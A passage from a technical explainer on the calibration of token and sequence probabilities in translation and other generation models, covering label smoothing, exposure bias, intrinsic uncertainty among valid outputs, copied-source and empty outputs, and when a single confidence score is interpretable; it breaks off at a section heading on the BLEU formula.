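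| German–English, recurrent (NMT) | 3.5 | 2.2 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| English–German, transformer | 2.9 | 5.4 | 1.7 | 98.8 | 98.8 |

For the recurrent models, improving token probabilities on reference prefixes also brought expected and actual BLEU closer together in generation. The transformer is a strange exception. Kumar and Sarawagi report that its 100 samples were nearly identical, which would put its expected BLEU close to 100. Its actual BLEU was about 28, so the gap should be nearer 70 than the reported 98.8, and part of that figure probably comes from a calculation error. Near-identical samples are also hard to reconcile with a model whose token probabilities were slightly too low.

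Calibration also affects which translation the model produces. In an example from the same paper, the correct output is "That's awesome". The model gives "That's" a probability of 0.6 and "It's" 0.4. It then gives "awesome" 0.6 after "That's", and "ok" 0.91 after "It's". "It's ok" therefore has the higher total probability, 0.364 against 0.360. With the correct first-step probabilities, 0.7 and 0.3, "That's awesome" would be ahead by 0.42 to 0.27. Greedy decoding would have produced the correct output either way, because the error only matters when the search compares whole sequences. Miscalibration may be one reason translation quality falls as the beam gets wider. Widening the transformer's beam from 4 to 12 lowered its BLEU score by 1.2 points before recalibration and 0.4 after. For the eight-layer English–German model, recalibration made the drop slightly larger.

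### Label smoothing

The transformer's training differed in another way. Instead of a target probability of 1 for the reference token, it used 0.9 and spread the remaining 0.1 over the rest of the vocabulary. This is label smoothing. With a vocabulary of $K$ tokens and a smoothing rate $\alpha$, the target for token $k$ is

$$y_k^{\text{LS}} = y_k (1 - \alpha) + \frac{\alpha}{K}$$

where $y_k$ is 1 for the reference token and 0 for the others. A model that gives the reference token 0.999 now pays a penalty, which discourages overconfidence.

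Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2019), in *When Does Label Smoothing Help?*, tested how label smoothing affects the calibration of an English–German transformer, again with correct prefixes. The ECE was 5.6 without smoothing and 1.9 with it. Temperature scaling of the unsmoothed model gave a similar ECE of 1.8. The smoothed model had a higher BLEU score, although it gave the references a lower log-probability. Temperature scaling didn't reproduce the improvement in BLEU.

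The recurrent models in this research are obsolete, but label smoothing is still relevant to current language models. Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025), in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, applied it when fine-tuning several open models on instructions, a step that otherwise makes calibration worse. Smoothing reduced the calibration error with almost no change in accuracy on multiple-choice questions. The benefit was clear for an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and much smaller for the three- and one-billion-parameter versions. Huang and colleagues attribute the difference to small models with large vocabularies being less able to become overconfident.

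### When the model writes the prefix

In free-running generation, the model conditions on its own previous tokens, including any mistakes. The footballer's sentence can serve as an example again, extended to "Je serai titulaire samedi" ("I will start on Saturday").

1. During training, the decoder learns to predict "on" after "I will start" and "Saturday" after "I will start on". People wrote all of these prefixes.
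2. In generation, the decoder produces "I will" and then chooses "begin" over "start". No reference is available to correct the choice.
3. "I will begin" is now the prefix. The model computes its next probabilities from a context containing its own mistake.
4. "on" and "Saturday" may still get 0.95 each, since they fit both the source and the prefix. The sentence is wrong, but most of its tokens look safe.
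5. Some mistakes produce a prefix unlike anything in the training data, such as a repeated phrase. The model's probabilities there have had no training to correct them, so another mistake is more likely, and it joins the prefix too.

Steps 3 to 5 describe exposure bias. Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues warned in *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015) that such errors can accumulate quickly along a sequence. *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015) explains that a teacher-forced model is exposed during training only to words that branch off the reference path by one step. *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026) treats exposure bias as covariate shift, the general problem of using a model on inputs drawn from a different distribution than its training inputs.

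A generated prefix soon differs from the reference. Liu, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence-Aware Scheduled Sampling for Neural Machine Translation*, found that an English–German transformer's top prediction matched the reference token at about 70% of positions in the training data. If the matches were independent, greedy output would share its first five tokens with the reference in only about 17% of sentences. Most of these differences are harmless, because another wording can be just as good and just as typical of the training data, but some lead to the problem in step 5.

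A teacher-forced pass over the model's own output does not remove the problem, because it uses the same prefixes that the model generated. Alves and Vermeersch score their model's answers this way, so good calibration on reference prefixes does not guarantee that scores like theirs are well calibrated.

A model's confidence can depend on who appears to have written a text. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, showed six language models an answer to a multiple-choice question, either in the model's own turn of the conversation or in the user's. They asked whether the answer was correct and measured the probability of "true", which was on average 15.8 percentage points higher when the answer was in the model's turn. The researchers inserted each of the four options themselves instead of letting the models choose,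 so the answer's position in the conversation caused the difference.

### From 1.39 to 15.83

Wang, Tu and colleagues (2020), in *On the Inference Calibration of Neural Machine Translation*, compared calibration on reference prefixes with calibration in generation. They trained transformers with label smoothing on 4.5 million English–German sentence pairs, and on English–Japanese and Chinese–English data. For English–German, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 1.39 with reference prefixes and 15.83 in generation. It was also higher in generation for the other two language pairs.

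In generation, the output may differ from the reference in length or word order, so tokens can't be compared position by position. Wang and colleagues instead used translation error rate (TER), which finds a small set of edits that turns the output into the reference by inserting, deleting or replacing words, or moving blocks of words. TER labels each generated token as correct, substituted or inserted, and substitutions and insertions count as errors. If the output is "I will begin on Saturday" and the reference is "I will start on Saturday", "begin" is a substitution and the other four tokens are correct.

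Wang and colleagues used the same labels to find which tokens were miscalibrated. They retrained the models without 100,000 of the sentence pairs, then translated those pairs. They called a token overconfident or underconfident if its bin's confidence was too far above or below the bin's accuracy. They compared each kind of token's share of the miscalibrated tokens with its share of all tokens. In Chinese–English, for example, the 3,000 most frequent tokens made up 87.6% of all tokens but 77.3% of the overconfident ones.

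Word fragments and rarer tokens were more often miscalibrated in both directions. Verbs tended to be overconfident, while adjectives were underconfident in the two larger data sets. Tokens that translate several source words were more often underconfident, and tokens that share one source word with others were more often overconfident. Underconfidence was most common in the first third of a sentence, but overconfidence was about equally common throughout. If overconfidence came mainly from mistakes accumulating in the prefix, it should increase towards the end of the sentence, so this result is evidence against the simplest exposure-bias explanation.

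Overconfident tokens coincided more with mistranslated and superfluous words, and underconfident tokens more with omissions. The associations were modest, with similarities of 0.39, 0.34 and 0.32 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

Wang and colleagues also varied the training method for English–German:

| Label smoothing | Dropout | BLEU, beam of 10 | ECE in generation | Overconfident tokens | Underconfident tokens |
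|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 23.03 | 25.49 | 58.3% | 9.6% |
| Yes | No | 24.51 | 14.99 | 42.3% | 17.3% |
| No | Yes | 27.52 | 20.75 | 52.3% | 10.1% |
| Yes | Yes | 27.65 | 14.26 | 39.7% | 14.1% |
| Graduated | Yes | 27.76 | 5.07 | 29.1% | 31.6% |

Dropout switches off random parts of the network during training. Graduated smoothing, which they propose, uses a rate of 0.3 for tokens that an ordinary smoothed model predicts with a confidence above 0.7, no smoothing below 0.3, and 0.1 in between. It reduced the ECE by almost two thirds but hardly changed BLEU. Making the whole network wider raised BLEU by about one point and the ECE to 16.09. Widening only the encoder raised BLEU slightly more and kept the ECE at 14.83, which suggests that larger models are more overconfident because of the decoder's size.

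### Why the two translation studies seem to disagree

Wang and colleagues write that their low error on reference prefixes agrees with Kumar and Sarawagi, who had actually called their models surprisingly miscalibrated. Most of the disagreement disappears when the results are side by side:

| Test | Label smoothing | Prefix | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and Sarawagi, five recurrent models | No | Reference | 3.3 to 9.8 |
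| Müller and colleagues, transformer | No | Reference | 5.6 |
| Kumar and Sarawagi, transformer | Yes | Reference | 2.9 |
| Müller and colleagues, transformer | Yes | Reference | 1.9 |
| Wang and colleagues, transformer | Yes | Reference | 1.39 |
| Wang and colleagues, transformer | Yes | Model's own | 15.83 |

Label smoothing seems to matter more than architecture, since the transformer without it falls within the range of the recurrent models. The comparison is rough because Kumar and Sarawagi's figures use their weighted ECE, while Wang and colleagues use only the top token. Smoothing doesn't explain all the differences. In initial measurements, Kumar and Sarawagi found that a seventh model, an English–French convolutional network, was well calibrated, but they couldn't say why. Teacher-forced probabilities are approximately calibrated on reference prefixes for some models, so users have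 to test the particular model.

### How much of the gap comes from the labels

The figures 1.39 and 15.83 were computed with different prefixes and different definitions of a correct token. The difference in definition can matter a lot. Suppose that half of all translators would translate a sentence one way and half another way, and that both translations have ten tokens but begin with different ones. A perfect model gives each opening token a probability of 0.5 and each of the remaining nine tokens a probability of 1, because the first token determines which translation it is.

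On reference prefixes, this model has an ECE of zero. Its first prediction has a confidence of 0.5 and is right half the time, and its later predictions have a confidence of 1 and are always right. In generation, the model produces one of the translations, and half the time the reference is the other one. Suppose five of the nine later tokens occur in both translations. TER counts those five as correct every time and the other four only half the time, so tokens with a confidence of 1 have an accuracy of 0.78. These tokens make up nine-tenths of the output, so the ECE is 0.9 × 0.22 = 0.20. That is more than Wang and colleagues measured, although this model has no exposure bias and never makes a mistake.

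When the model is given a reference prefix, the earlier words show which wording the translator chose, so later tokens are easy to predict. In generation, the model chooses its own wording, and TER compares it with the translator's. Intrinsic uncertainty, meaning that a sentence has several valid translations, can therefore look like overconfidence.

The training experiments don't separate the two causes, although the ECE varied from 25.49 to 5.07 with the same labelling method. Lowering a model's confidence brings it closer to the model's TER accuracy even if TER is marking good synonyms as wrong. The graduated version more than doubled the share of underconfident tokens, so it may be underconfident by a fairer standard. A better test would ask people which generated tokens are acceptable. Another would apply TER to a second human translation of each sentence, to see how many good tokens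 it rejects. Without such a test, the ECE of 15.83 is best read as the combined effect of the model's own prefixes, the search and the labels.

### Programs as a test case

In *Calibrated Interpretation*, Stengel-Eskin and Van Durme (2022) studied calibration in semantic parsing, in which a model turns a request in ordinary language into a program. For individual tokens, they used teacher forcing, feeding the model the reference prefix, because a token at step $t$ can only be compared with the reference token at step $t$ if everything before it matches. For whole programs, they used the probabilities from normal generation, since the system would run the program that the model wrote.

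At the token level, most models fine-tuned on dialogue tasks such as scheduling meetings were fairly well calibrated, but the same kinds of models were clearly overconfident when writing SQL queries. The SQL sets had far fewer training examples, but that was not the main reason for the difference. Training a small model on equally few dialogue examples raised its ECE on dialogue from 1.27 to 2.40, compared with 7.64 on SQL. On one of the SQL sets, confidence rose as the questions became less like the training data, even though accuracy tended to fall.

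For whole programs in one of the dialogue sets, calibration depended on how the token probabilities were combined. Taking the minimum gave an ECE of 6.23 for one large model and 8.29 for another. Taking the mean gave 16.85 and 18.01, because many easy syntax tokens outweighed the doubtful ones. A third model, with a more specialised design, had an ECE of about 5.5 either way.

They also changed what counted as correct for SQL. Exact match to a reference program rejects "x < 5 AND x > 0" if the reference has "x > 0 AND x < 5". Execution accuracy runs both programs on several databases and compares the results. Measured this way, the model they tested was much less overconfident, but its accuracy was still below its confidence at every level. Strict labels therefore accounted for part of the apparent overconfidence, and the rest was real. Translation has many more acceptable wordings than SQL,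 so the labels probably account for more of the gap there, though the SQL result doesn't show how much.

### Evidence that needs no labels

Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, avoid labels by comparing two averages. One is the negative log-probability that a model gives its own sampled text at step $t$, and the other is what it gives human text at the same step:

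$$H_t = \mathbb{E}_{\hat{y} \sim \text{model}}\left[-\ln p(\hat{y}_t \mid x, \hat{y}_{<t})\right], \qquad L_t = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \text{human}}\left[-\ln p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

The first average measures how the model behaves when it continues from its own text, and the second measures how it behaves under teacher forcing, where every prefix is human-written. The two averages would be equal if the model's distribution matched human writing.

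They tested base models, which have had no instruction tuning, with up to 72 billion parameters, on Wikipedia passages, stories and programming problems. On human text, the average stayed flat or fell slightly as the text went on. On the models' own text it rose, and the gap widened over as many as 1,024 tokens. They attribute this to sampling, which sometimes picks a rare token and leaves the model in an unfamiliar context where it is less certain about everything that follows. On ordinary text, the gap hardly changed with model size in the two older model families. In the two newer ones it shrank roughly as model size to the power −0.13, so reducing it tenfold would take a model about 50 million times as large. The gap shrank faster with size on code.

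These models became less confident as they generated more text, while Wang and colleagues' translation models were mostly overconfident. The decoding method probably explains much of the difference. Cao and colleagues sampled from the full distribution, including unlikely tokens, while beam search favours probable ones. Lowering the temperature or tuning the model on instructions reduced the entropy of the generated text, and in the largest instruction-tuned models the entropy became too low. Whether a generated prefix raises or lowers confidence therefore depends on both the decoding method and the training.

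Researchers who train a small model to imitate a larger one have another way to do without references, because the larger model can supply probabilities after any prefix. *DistillLens* (2026) uses a measure called excess accumulated error:

$$\text{ExAccErr}(l) = \frac{R(l) - l\,\epsilon(l)}{l\,\epsilon(l)} \times 100\%$$

$R(l)$ is the small model's total divergence from the large one over $l$ tokens when the small model writes the prefixes, and $\epsilon(l)$ is the average divergence per token when the large model writes them. A value of zero means that the small model's own prefixes add no divergence. *Beyond Next-Token Alignment* (2026) made a similar comparison for models that handle images and text, using 1,000 held-out responses of more than 100 tokens. The gap between the total with the model's own prefixes and the total with the correct ones widened with length. It would widen even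 if the gap per token were constant, so the widening alone isn't evidence that errors compound.

The size of the effect also depends on the kind of output. *Autoregressive Speech Enhancement via Acoustic Tokens* (2025) tested a model that cleans up noisy recordings by generating audio tokens, and found that quality dropped considerably from teacher forcing to beam search. It cites evidence that the errors behind this drop matter less for text.

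### Training on imperfect prefixes

If the problem comes from training only on human prefixes, one remedy is to train on other prefixes too. Bengio and colleagues proposed scheduled sampling, which starts training with the true previous tokens and gradually replaces more of them with the model's own predictions. It helped in several tasks and was part of their winning entry in a 2015 image-captioning competition.

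Liu and colleagues modified scheduled sampling so that the choice of decoder input depends on the teacher-forced probability of the reference token. Up to 0.9, the model gets the reference token. Between 0.9 and 0.95 it gets its own prediction, and above 0.95 it gets a random word from the same sentence, which imitates wrong word order. This raised BLEU for English–German from 27.90 to 28.91, compared with 28.40 for ordinary scheduled sampling. The method uses teacher-forced probabilities on reference prefixes and relies on them being well calibrated there.

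Soft Teacher Forcing, which Fahes and colleagues published in October 2026, mixes the true token with the model's prediction instead of choosing between them. The model first processes the true text once, which gives a probability distribution at every position. The method then averages the vocabulary's embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the network) using those probabilities as weights. This average is the soft token. The training input at position $i$ is

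$$e_i^{\text{final}} = \alpha\, e_i^{\text{soft}} + (1 - \alpha)\, e_i$$

where $e_i$ is the embedding of the true token and $\alpha$ is a random number, usually close to 0 or 1. The target stays the same, so the model learns to continue correctly from a prefix that its own predictions have blurred.

On GSM8K's grade-school math problems, a two-billion-parameter model got 44.7% right after ordinary fine-tuning and 49.3% after Soft Teacher Forcing. It got 46.4% with scheduled sampling and 41.5% with label smoothing, so a technique that improves calibration can reduce accuracy on reasoning problems. Across seven models, Soft Teacher Forcing raised accuracy by 2.1 to 4.1 percentage points. Training with it took 42% longer, and all the tests were on mathematics.

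When Fahes and colleagues computed the soft tokens one after another, each from the previous ones, which is even closer to real generation, accuracy fell as the chain grew beyond a few steps. Their experiments measured only accuracy, so it is still unknown whether the method makes a model's token probabilities better calibrated on its own output.

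## When many outputs are correct

Even a well-trained model working from a prefix without mistakes can give a correct translation a low probability, because most sentences have many good translations and their probabilities add up to at most 1. The effect is large in translation and much smaller in tasks such as grammar correction. Researchers can measure it by comparing several human outputs for the same input.

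### How training divides the probability

Suppose a training set contains "Je vais commencer" four times, with the translation "I will begin" three times and "I will start" once. After the prefix "I will", three examples have "begin" as the only correct token, and the fourth has "start". If the model gives "begin" the probability $p$ and "start" the rest, its average loss on the four examples is

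$$L(p) = -\tfrac{3}{4}\ln p - \tfrac{1}{4}\ln(1-p)$$

The average loss has zero slope at $p = 3/4$, where it reaches its minimum of 0.56. If the model instead gave "begin" a probability of 0.99, the loss on the fourth example would be 4.6 and the average would rise to 1.16. The model therefore does best by learning how often translators choose each word, so "start" gets a probability of 0.25 even though it is good English.

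Dinh and Niehues (2026), in *Sigmoid Head for Quality Estimation under Language Ambiguity*, make this argument with the same two verbs and distinguish two causes. The softmax can't give two correct tokens probabilities near 1 at once, and training uses one reference at a time and treats every other token as wrong. Removing the softmax alone doesn't solve the problem, because even if each token had its own independent probability, "start" would still be the right answer in one example and a wrong answer in three, so 0.25 would still minimise its loss. Label smoothing makes the penalty milder, but each example still favours a single token. Some methods pool the probabilities of alternative tokens or decouple them during training, but they need a way to guess which alternatives are acceptable.

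Ott, Auli and colleagues (2018), in *Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation*, tested whether models learn these frequencies. They picked ten words in the translations of a training set and replaced each with one of two new words at a fixed rate, then trained a model on the altered data. When they sampled from the model, drawing each token at random in proportion to its probability, the two new words appeared at almost exactly the rates in the data. Beam search used the more common word too often, even though the model's probabilities were accurate.

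Splits in probability between equally good words multiply over a sentence. If a 20-token translation has ten places where two words are equally good, and the choices are independent, the sentence has $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ correct translations. A perfect model gives each a probability of about 0.001. Although each translation is as good as possible, the geometric mean of its token probabilities is 0.71 and its mean margin is 0.5.

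A model can also split probability this way because it lacks knowledge. In *Tackling Intrinsic Uncertainty with SCONES*, Stahlberg (2022) illustrates both cases with one sentence translated between English and German. For "The pixel will receive updates until October 2026", a model may hesitate between "Der Pixel" and "Das Pixel" because it doesn't know the German gender of the phone's name. From German to English, "The pixel phone gets updates till 10/2026" is another acceptable translation.

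### Good translations with scores near zero

Dinh and Niehues looked for such cases in German–English output, using a seven-billion-parameter translation model. Human judges had rated the translations on a scale with a maximum of 1. The table compares those ratings with the probability the model gave the whole translation.

| Translation | Human rating | Model's probability | Probabilities at the contested word |
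|---|---|---|---|
| "Brief note on the press – Friday" | 0.98 | 0.02 | Short 0.40, A 0.34, Brief 0.19, Quick 0.04 |
| "Function: Switch to the next program step (display)" | 0.97 | 0.00 | Switch 0.05; five rival verbs, from Advance at 0.08 up to Proceed at 0.12 |
| "Fast delivery and good workmanship" | 0.96 | 0.19 | processing 0.57, workmanship 0.30, handling 0.03 |

In the second row, at least six verbs would be acceptable, and the model gives the most likely one a probability of only 0.12. Any choice would therefore have scored low. Dinh and Niehues selected the examples by hand, so the examples show that the problem occurs in a current model but not how often.

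The third row is less clear-cut because the German word, "Verarbeitung", can mean either processing in general or the workmanship of a product. In what looks like a customer review, "workmanship" is right and the model's first choice, "processing", is probably a mistake. Dinh and Niehues list both as valid alternatives. If "processing" is wrong, the split in this row partly reflects the model's uncertainty about the context, yet it looks the same as the harmless split between "Short" and "Brief".

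### A quarter of the probability in 10,000 translations

Ott and colleagues measured how widely a good model spreads its probability. Their convolutional English–French system was trained on 35.5 million sentence pairs. Three professional translators compared its output with human references for 500 sentences, without knowing which was which. They preferred the system 46.4% of the time and the reference 42.0%, so poor translation quality can't explain the spread in probability.

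For each sentence in a held-out set, the researchers drew 10,000 translations from the model, which together covered only 24.9% of the probability on average. Beam search, which finds probable translations more efficiently, covered 14.6% with 5 candidates and 22.4% with 200. Each method therefore missed translations that held about three quarters of the probability or more.

Still, only 20% of the tokens in the beam-search output had a probability below 0.7. An output can have a low probability even when most of its tokens have high ones, because its probability is the product of the token probabilities and shrinks with length. Thirty tokens at 0.9 each give about 0.04.

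Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, found the same flatness in transformers. On news translation between English and German, 1,000 samples covered between 6.9% and 9.1% of the probability on average. For 46.7% of the English-to-German sentences, all 1,000 samples were different. The beam search translation appeared among the samples for fewer than half of the sentences in each direction. They conclude that the most probable translation is close to arbitrary, and that users should choose a translation by looking at many samples together.

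### The probability of being written and the probability of being right

A flat distribution may still be accurate. Ott and colleagues tested this with sets of translations, because a single long translation almost never matches a reference exactly. If the model's probabilities are right, then for any set $S$ of candidate translations,

$$\Pr(\text{the human translation is in } S) = \sum_{y \in S} p(y \mid x)$$

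For each sentence, they added up the probabilities of the 200 translations that beam search found. They then sorted the sentences into ten equal groups by this total and checked how often the reference translation was among the 200. The observed rates closely matched the predicted ones on both held-out data and a separate test set. In the group with the lowest totals, the reference was never among the 200.

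The sentence "(The President cut off the speaker)" occurs 798 times in the training data, with 36 different French translations. The model's probabilities for these translations were close to their actual frequencies.

This is good calibration, but a calibrated probability of 0.03 for a translation means only that about 3 translators in 100 would write exactly those words. The reader wants to know whether a competent translator would accept them. For the invented sentence with 1,024 correct translations, the probability that a translator would write a particular one is 0.001, while the probability that a competent translator would accept it is 1. The two probabilities are equal only when the input has a single acceptable output, and better calibration on references can't make them equal otherwise.

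### More spread than the translators'

Freedom of wording doesn't account for all of the spread. Ott and colleagues collected ten extra translations, by ten different people, for each of 500 sentences from the English–French and English–German test sets. They used these to estimate the expected BLEU between two independent translations of the same sentence:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p,\; y' \sim p}\left[\text{BLEU}(y, y')\right]$$

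If the model's distribution $p$ matched that of human translators, two samples from the model would overlap as much as two human translations do.

| Language pair | Two human translations | Two model samples |
|---|---|---|
| English–French | 44.5 | 28.6 |
| English–German | 32.1 | 24.2 |

The model's samples differed from each other much more than the translators' versions did, and many were poor. Ott and colleagues compared each of 200 sampled French translations with the closest of the ten human ones. The average sentence-level BLEU was 39.1, against 65.7 for the five translations from a narrow beam.

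The two results are consistent because the test with sets covers only the 200 most probable translations, while the comparison of samples covers the whole distribution, most of which lies outside those 200. A model can also give a group of outputs the right total probability while getting the individual probabilities wrong. In one experiment, Ott and colleagues replaced a known share of training translations with copies of the source sentence. When that share was low, the model produced too few exact copies, but exact and partial copies together matched the rate in the data. The model had spread the probability of an exact copy over many near-copies that were never in its training data.

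Ott and colleagues suspect that neural translation models are too smooth as functions to put high probability on one sentence and almost none on similar ones. Eikema (2024) argues in *The Effect of Generalisation on the Inadequacy of the Mode* that models spread probability over many sentences because we want them to handle contexts they have never seen. Either way, models tend to give a good translation a lower probability than the share of human translators who would produce it.

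A shortage of training data flattens the distribution further. Eikema and Aziz also trained models on Nepali and Sinhala, which have little parallel text. On the test sentences for these languages, 1,000 samples covered less than 1% of the probability. All 1,000 samples differed for 86.8% of the sentences translated from Nepali into English, compared with 41.5% of those translated from German. English allows roughly the same freedom of wording in both cases, so most of the difference probably comes from what the Nepali model hadn't learned. Differences in subject matter between the test sets may explain some of it. A low probability for a single sentence could come from any of these sources.

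### Copies of the source sentence

Many correct translations share the probability, so a wrong output can have a higher probability than any one of them. The clearest case Ott and colleagues found comes from errors in the training data. Large translation corpora include text scraped from the web, and some of the "translations" just repeat the source sentence. Ott and colleagues counted a pair as a copy if the two sides shared at least half of their combined vocabulary, ignoring punctuation and numbers. Between 1.1% and 2.0% of the training pairs in their English–German and English–French data were copies. They call the effect of such errors extrinsic uncertainty, as opposed to the intrinsic uncertainty of the task.

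The English–French model then scored three texts for each held-out sentence: the reference, the beam-search output, and the English source itself, as if it were the French translation. The model gave the first token of the copy a very low probability, about equal to the fraction of copies in the training data. After about three tokens, the probabilities of the copied tokens were close to 1 and stayed there.

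The training data should produce this behavior. French translations rarely start with an English word, but those that start with several English words from the source are nearly always copies, so the next source word is almost certain to follow. Each conditional probability may therefore be accurate even though the output is completely wrong.

Invented numbers for a 30-token sentence illustrate the consequence for sequence scores. The copy's first three tokens have probabilities 0.01, 0.5 and 0.8, and the other 27 have probability 0.99 each. A good translation has 30 tokens with probability 0.8 each.

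| Sequence score | Copy of the source | Good translation |
|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.0030 | 0.0012 |
| Geometric mean | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Arithmetic mean | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| Minimum | 0.01 | 0.80 |

Only the minimum identifies the copy. But in another example from Dinh and Niehues, the model gave "Budgetary" a probability of 0.01 in the adequate translation "Budgetary policy: Tax revenue lower than expected", because it gave "Budget" a higher probability. The minimum would flag that translation too.

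Ott and colleagues noticed the problem when they plotted log-probability against BLEU for samples from four test sentences. One cluster had extremely high log-probability and almost no overlap with the reference. In these samples, the model had repeated the English source sentence, about a television series called "Wild West", almost word for word. Across the plots, samples with high BLEU always had high log-probability, but the log-probabilities of samples with low BLEU ranged from low to high.

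Beam search produces a copy only if it keeps the improbable first token long enough to reach the probable ones that follow, so wider beams produce more copies. In the English–French output, 2.6% of translations were copies with greedy decoding and 3.5% with a beam of 20. To test the cause, Ott and colleagues replaced some of the translations in a small clean data set with copies. With 1% copies, BLEU fell by 3.3 points for a beam of 20. With 10%, it fell by more than half for every beam except greedy decoding. Two simple measures removed most of the damage in real data: filtering out low-scoring training pairs, and discarding any candidate that shared at least half of its words with the source.

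A perfect model could behave in the same way. For the sentence with 1,024 equally good translations, each translation has a probability of about 0.001. If 1% of the training data are copies, the copy has a probability of 0.01 and is about ten times as probable as any correct translation.

The pattern also occurs outside copying. Cohen and Beck (2019), in *Empirical Analysis of Beam Search Performance Degradation in Neural Sequence Models*, studied three sequence tasks in which wider beams find more probable but lower-quality outputs. Eikema and Aziz summarise Cohen and Beck's finding for translation as an unlikely prefix followed by an almost deterministic suffix. Outputs like this get high scores when the score is an average over tokens.

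### Empty translations

An empty translation contains only the end marker, so its probability is that of a single token. The probability of a complete translation is the product of all its token probabilities, and it shrinks wherever the model divides probability among several acceptable wordings. In *Jam or Cream First?*, Stahlberg and Kumar (2022) compared beam search using four candidates with an exact search that finds the single most probable output. BLEU fell from 39.6 with beam search to 23.7 with exact search for German–English, and from 39.4 to 15.6 for English–German. The most probable outputs were too short, and earlier work had found that they were often empty.

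They also tested whether ambiguity causes this. They used an older statistical translation model to generate English-like translations of real German sentences, and varied how random its choices were. With little randomness, each German word almost always had the same translation, while with more, the same sentence could be translated in many ways. They trained a new model on each version of the data. As randomness increased, the most probable output became much worse than the one from beam search. This is stronger evidence than a comparison of natural languages, which differ in many ways at once, because the German sentences and the method stayed the same.

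### Measuring how much people disagree

Stahlberg, Kulikov and Kumar (2022), in *Uncertainty Determines the Adequacy of the Mode and the Tractability of Decoding*, measure intrinsic uncertainty without using a model. They take several human outputs for the same input and count how many edits separate them. With references $y_1, \ldots, y_n$, the uncertainty of the input is

$$u = \frac{\dfrac{2}{n(n-1)} \displaystyle\sum_{i<j} d_{\text{edit}}(y_i, y_j)}{\dfrac{1}{n}\displaystyle\sum_{i=1}^{n} |y_i|}$$

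The numerator is the average edit distance over all pairs of references, where the edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other. The denominator is the average length of the references. A value of zero means that all the references are identical.

"I will begin" and "I will start" differ by one substitution and have an average length of three words, so $u = 0.33$. Adding "I am going to start" gives pairwise distances of 1, 4 and 3, which average 2.67. The average length increases to 3.67 words, so $u$ rises to 0.73.

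They chose edit distance because measures such as BLEU are designed to tolerate differences in wording and word order, which $u$ should record. However, $u$ also counts differences caused by translators' mistakes. Their English–German data has only two references per sentence, so $u$ is a rough estimate for any one sentence.

They compared translation with grammatical error correction, in which a model rewrites a sentence to remove its mistakes. A faulty sentence usually has only a few natural corrections. Their two grammar test sets have ten and four corrections per sentence. At every sentence length, $u$ was higher for translation than for correction, and it rose with length in both tasks.

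### The same network on two tasks

Stahlberg and colleagues trained transformers of the same size on both tasks, so the architecture can't explain the differences between them:

| | Translation | Grammar correction |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the probability on the best outputs | Half the probability is within reach of a candidate list for only a tiny fraction of sentences | About 40% on the single best output, on average |
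| Effect of a wider beam | Quality peaks at 4 candidates, then drops sharply | Quality levels off at about 10 candidates |
| Sentences where beam search misses the most probable output | More than 20%, even with 500 candidates | None with more than 10 candidates |

For about three quarters of the sentences in the ten-reference grammar set, ten candidates covered more than half of the probability. For Ott and colleagues' French translations, 200 candidates covered 22.4%.

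Stahlberg and colleagues also checked that beam search wasn't missing probable outputs and making the distributions look flatter than they are. Adding a token can't raise an output's probability, so an exact search can abandon any partial output that is already less probable than the best complete ones. Using this search, they found the true 100 most probable outputs for most sentences. In all but one of their settings, the total probability of these outputs was within 0.001 of the total for those found by beam search.

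The relationship also holds across sentences within a task. For English–German, the rank correlation between $u$ and the total probability of the 100 best candidates was −0.53, so when human translators worded a sentence more differently, the model's probability tended to be more thinly spread. For grammar correction, the correlations were −0.23 and −0.51 on the two test sets.

Part of the correlation comes from length, since longer sentences have a higher $u$ and less probability on their best outputs. But Stahlberg and colleagues found the same trend among sentences of similar length. A correlation of −0.53 accounts for roughly 28% of the variation in ranks. The rest may come from the difficulty of the sentence, gaps in the model's training, or noise in an estimate based on two references. A low score therefore shouldn't be treated as a measure of only wording freedom or only difficulty.

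### Where a single score is readable

A token score for one example is easiest to interpret when the input has essentially one correct output. When a model transcribes clear speech or reads printed text, synonyms are rarely correct, so a high-probability alternative at some step usually indicates a possible mistake. The same applies to the final number in a sum or the letter of a multiple-choice option, unless the model's own reasoning in the prefix already determines the answer.

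Questions with short factual answers usually have only a few correct outputs. *Don't Throw Away Your Beams* (2025) found that when a language model with four billion parameters answered trivia questions, the first few beam-search candidates held most of the probability. The probability of one answer can still be split between wordings, such as "Kennedy" and "John F. Kennedy", so some methods group outputs by meaning before adding up their probabilities.

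Grammar correction lies in the middle, since people often accept several corrections of one sentence. A low score is a reasonable cue to recheck a correction, but the best output scores 40% on average, which shows that the score is far from the probability that the correction is right.

In translation, summarisation and open conversation, an output can score low because the input is difficult or because it has many acceptable outputs, and the score alone doesn't distinguish the two. Someone who sends the lowest-scoring translations to a human checker will catch some mistakes, but will also send many long sentences and many that have several good translations. A fixed threshold is especially hard to defend when the texts are of different kinds, since a user manual with standard phrases will pass more easily than an equally well translated essay.

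Even in these tasks, the probabilities for some inputs are easy to interpret. Most of the sentences for which Ott and colleagues' 200 candidates held nearly all of the probability were very short. A low probability is more suspicious for a greeting or a date than for a paragraph. A team can check its own material by having two or more people produce outputs for the same few hundred inputs and computing $u$ for each input.

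A high probability for a whole output is also easier to interpret than a high average over its tokens. If one complete translation has a probability above 0.5, every other wording must have less, so the model isn't dividing its probability among many equally likely alternatives, though it may still be overconfident. A high token average doesn't rule out such a division, because a long output can have a high average and a tiny total probability.

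## What BLEU can say about one sentence

Someone who sends the translations with the lowest confidence scores to a human checker needs to know whether those are the bad ones. Testing this requires a separate quality score for each translation, and researchers have often used BLEU, which needs only a reference translation and a few milliseconds of computing. Papineni and colleagues introduced BLEU in 2002 to compare whole translation systems on whole test sets. It is much less reliable on a single sentence, partly because of its formula.

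### The formula

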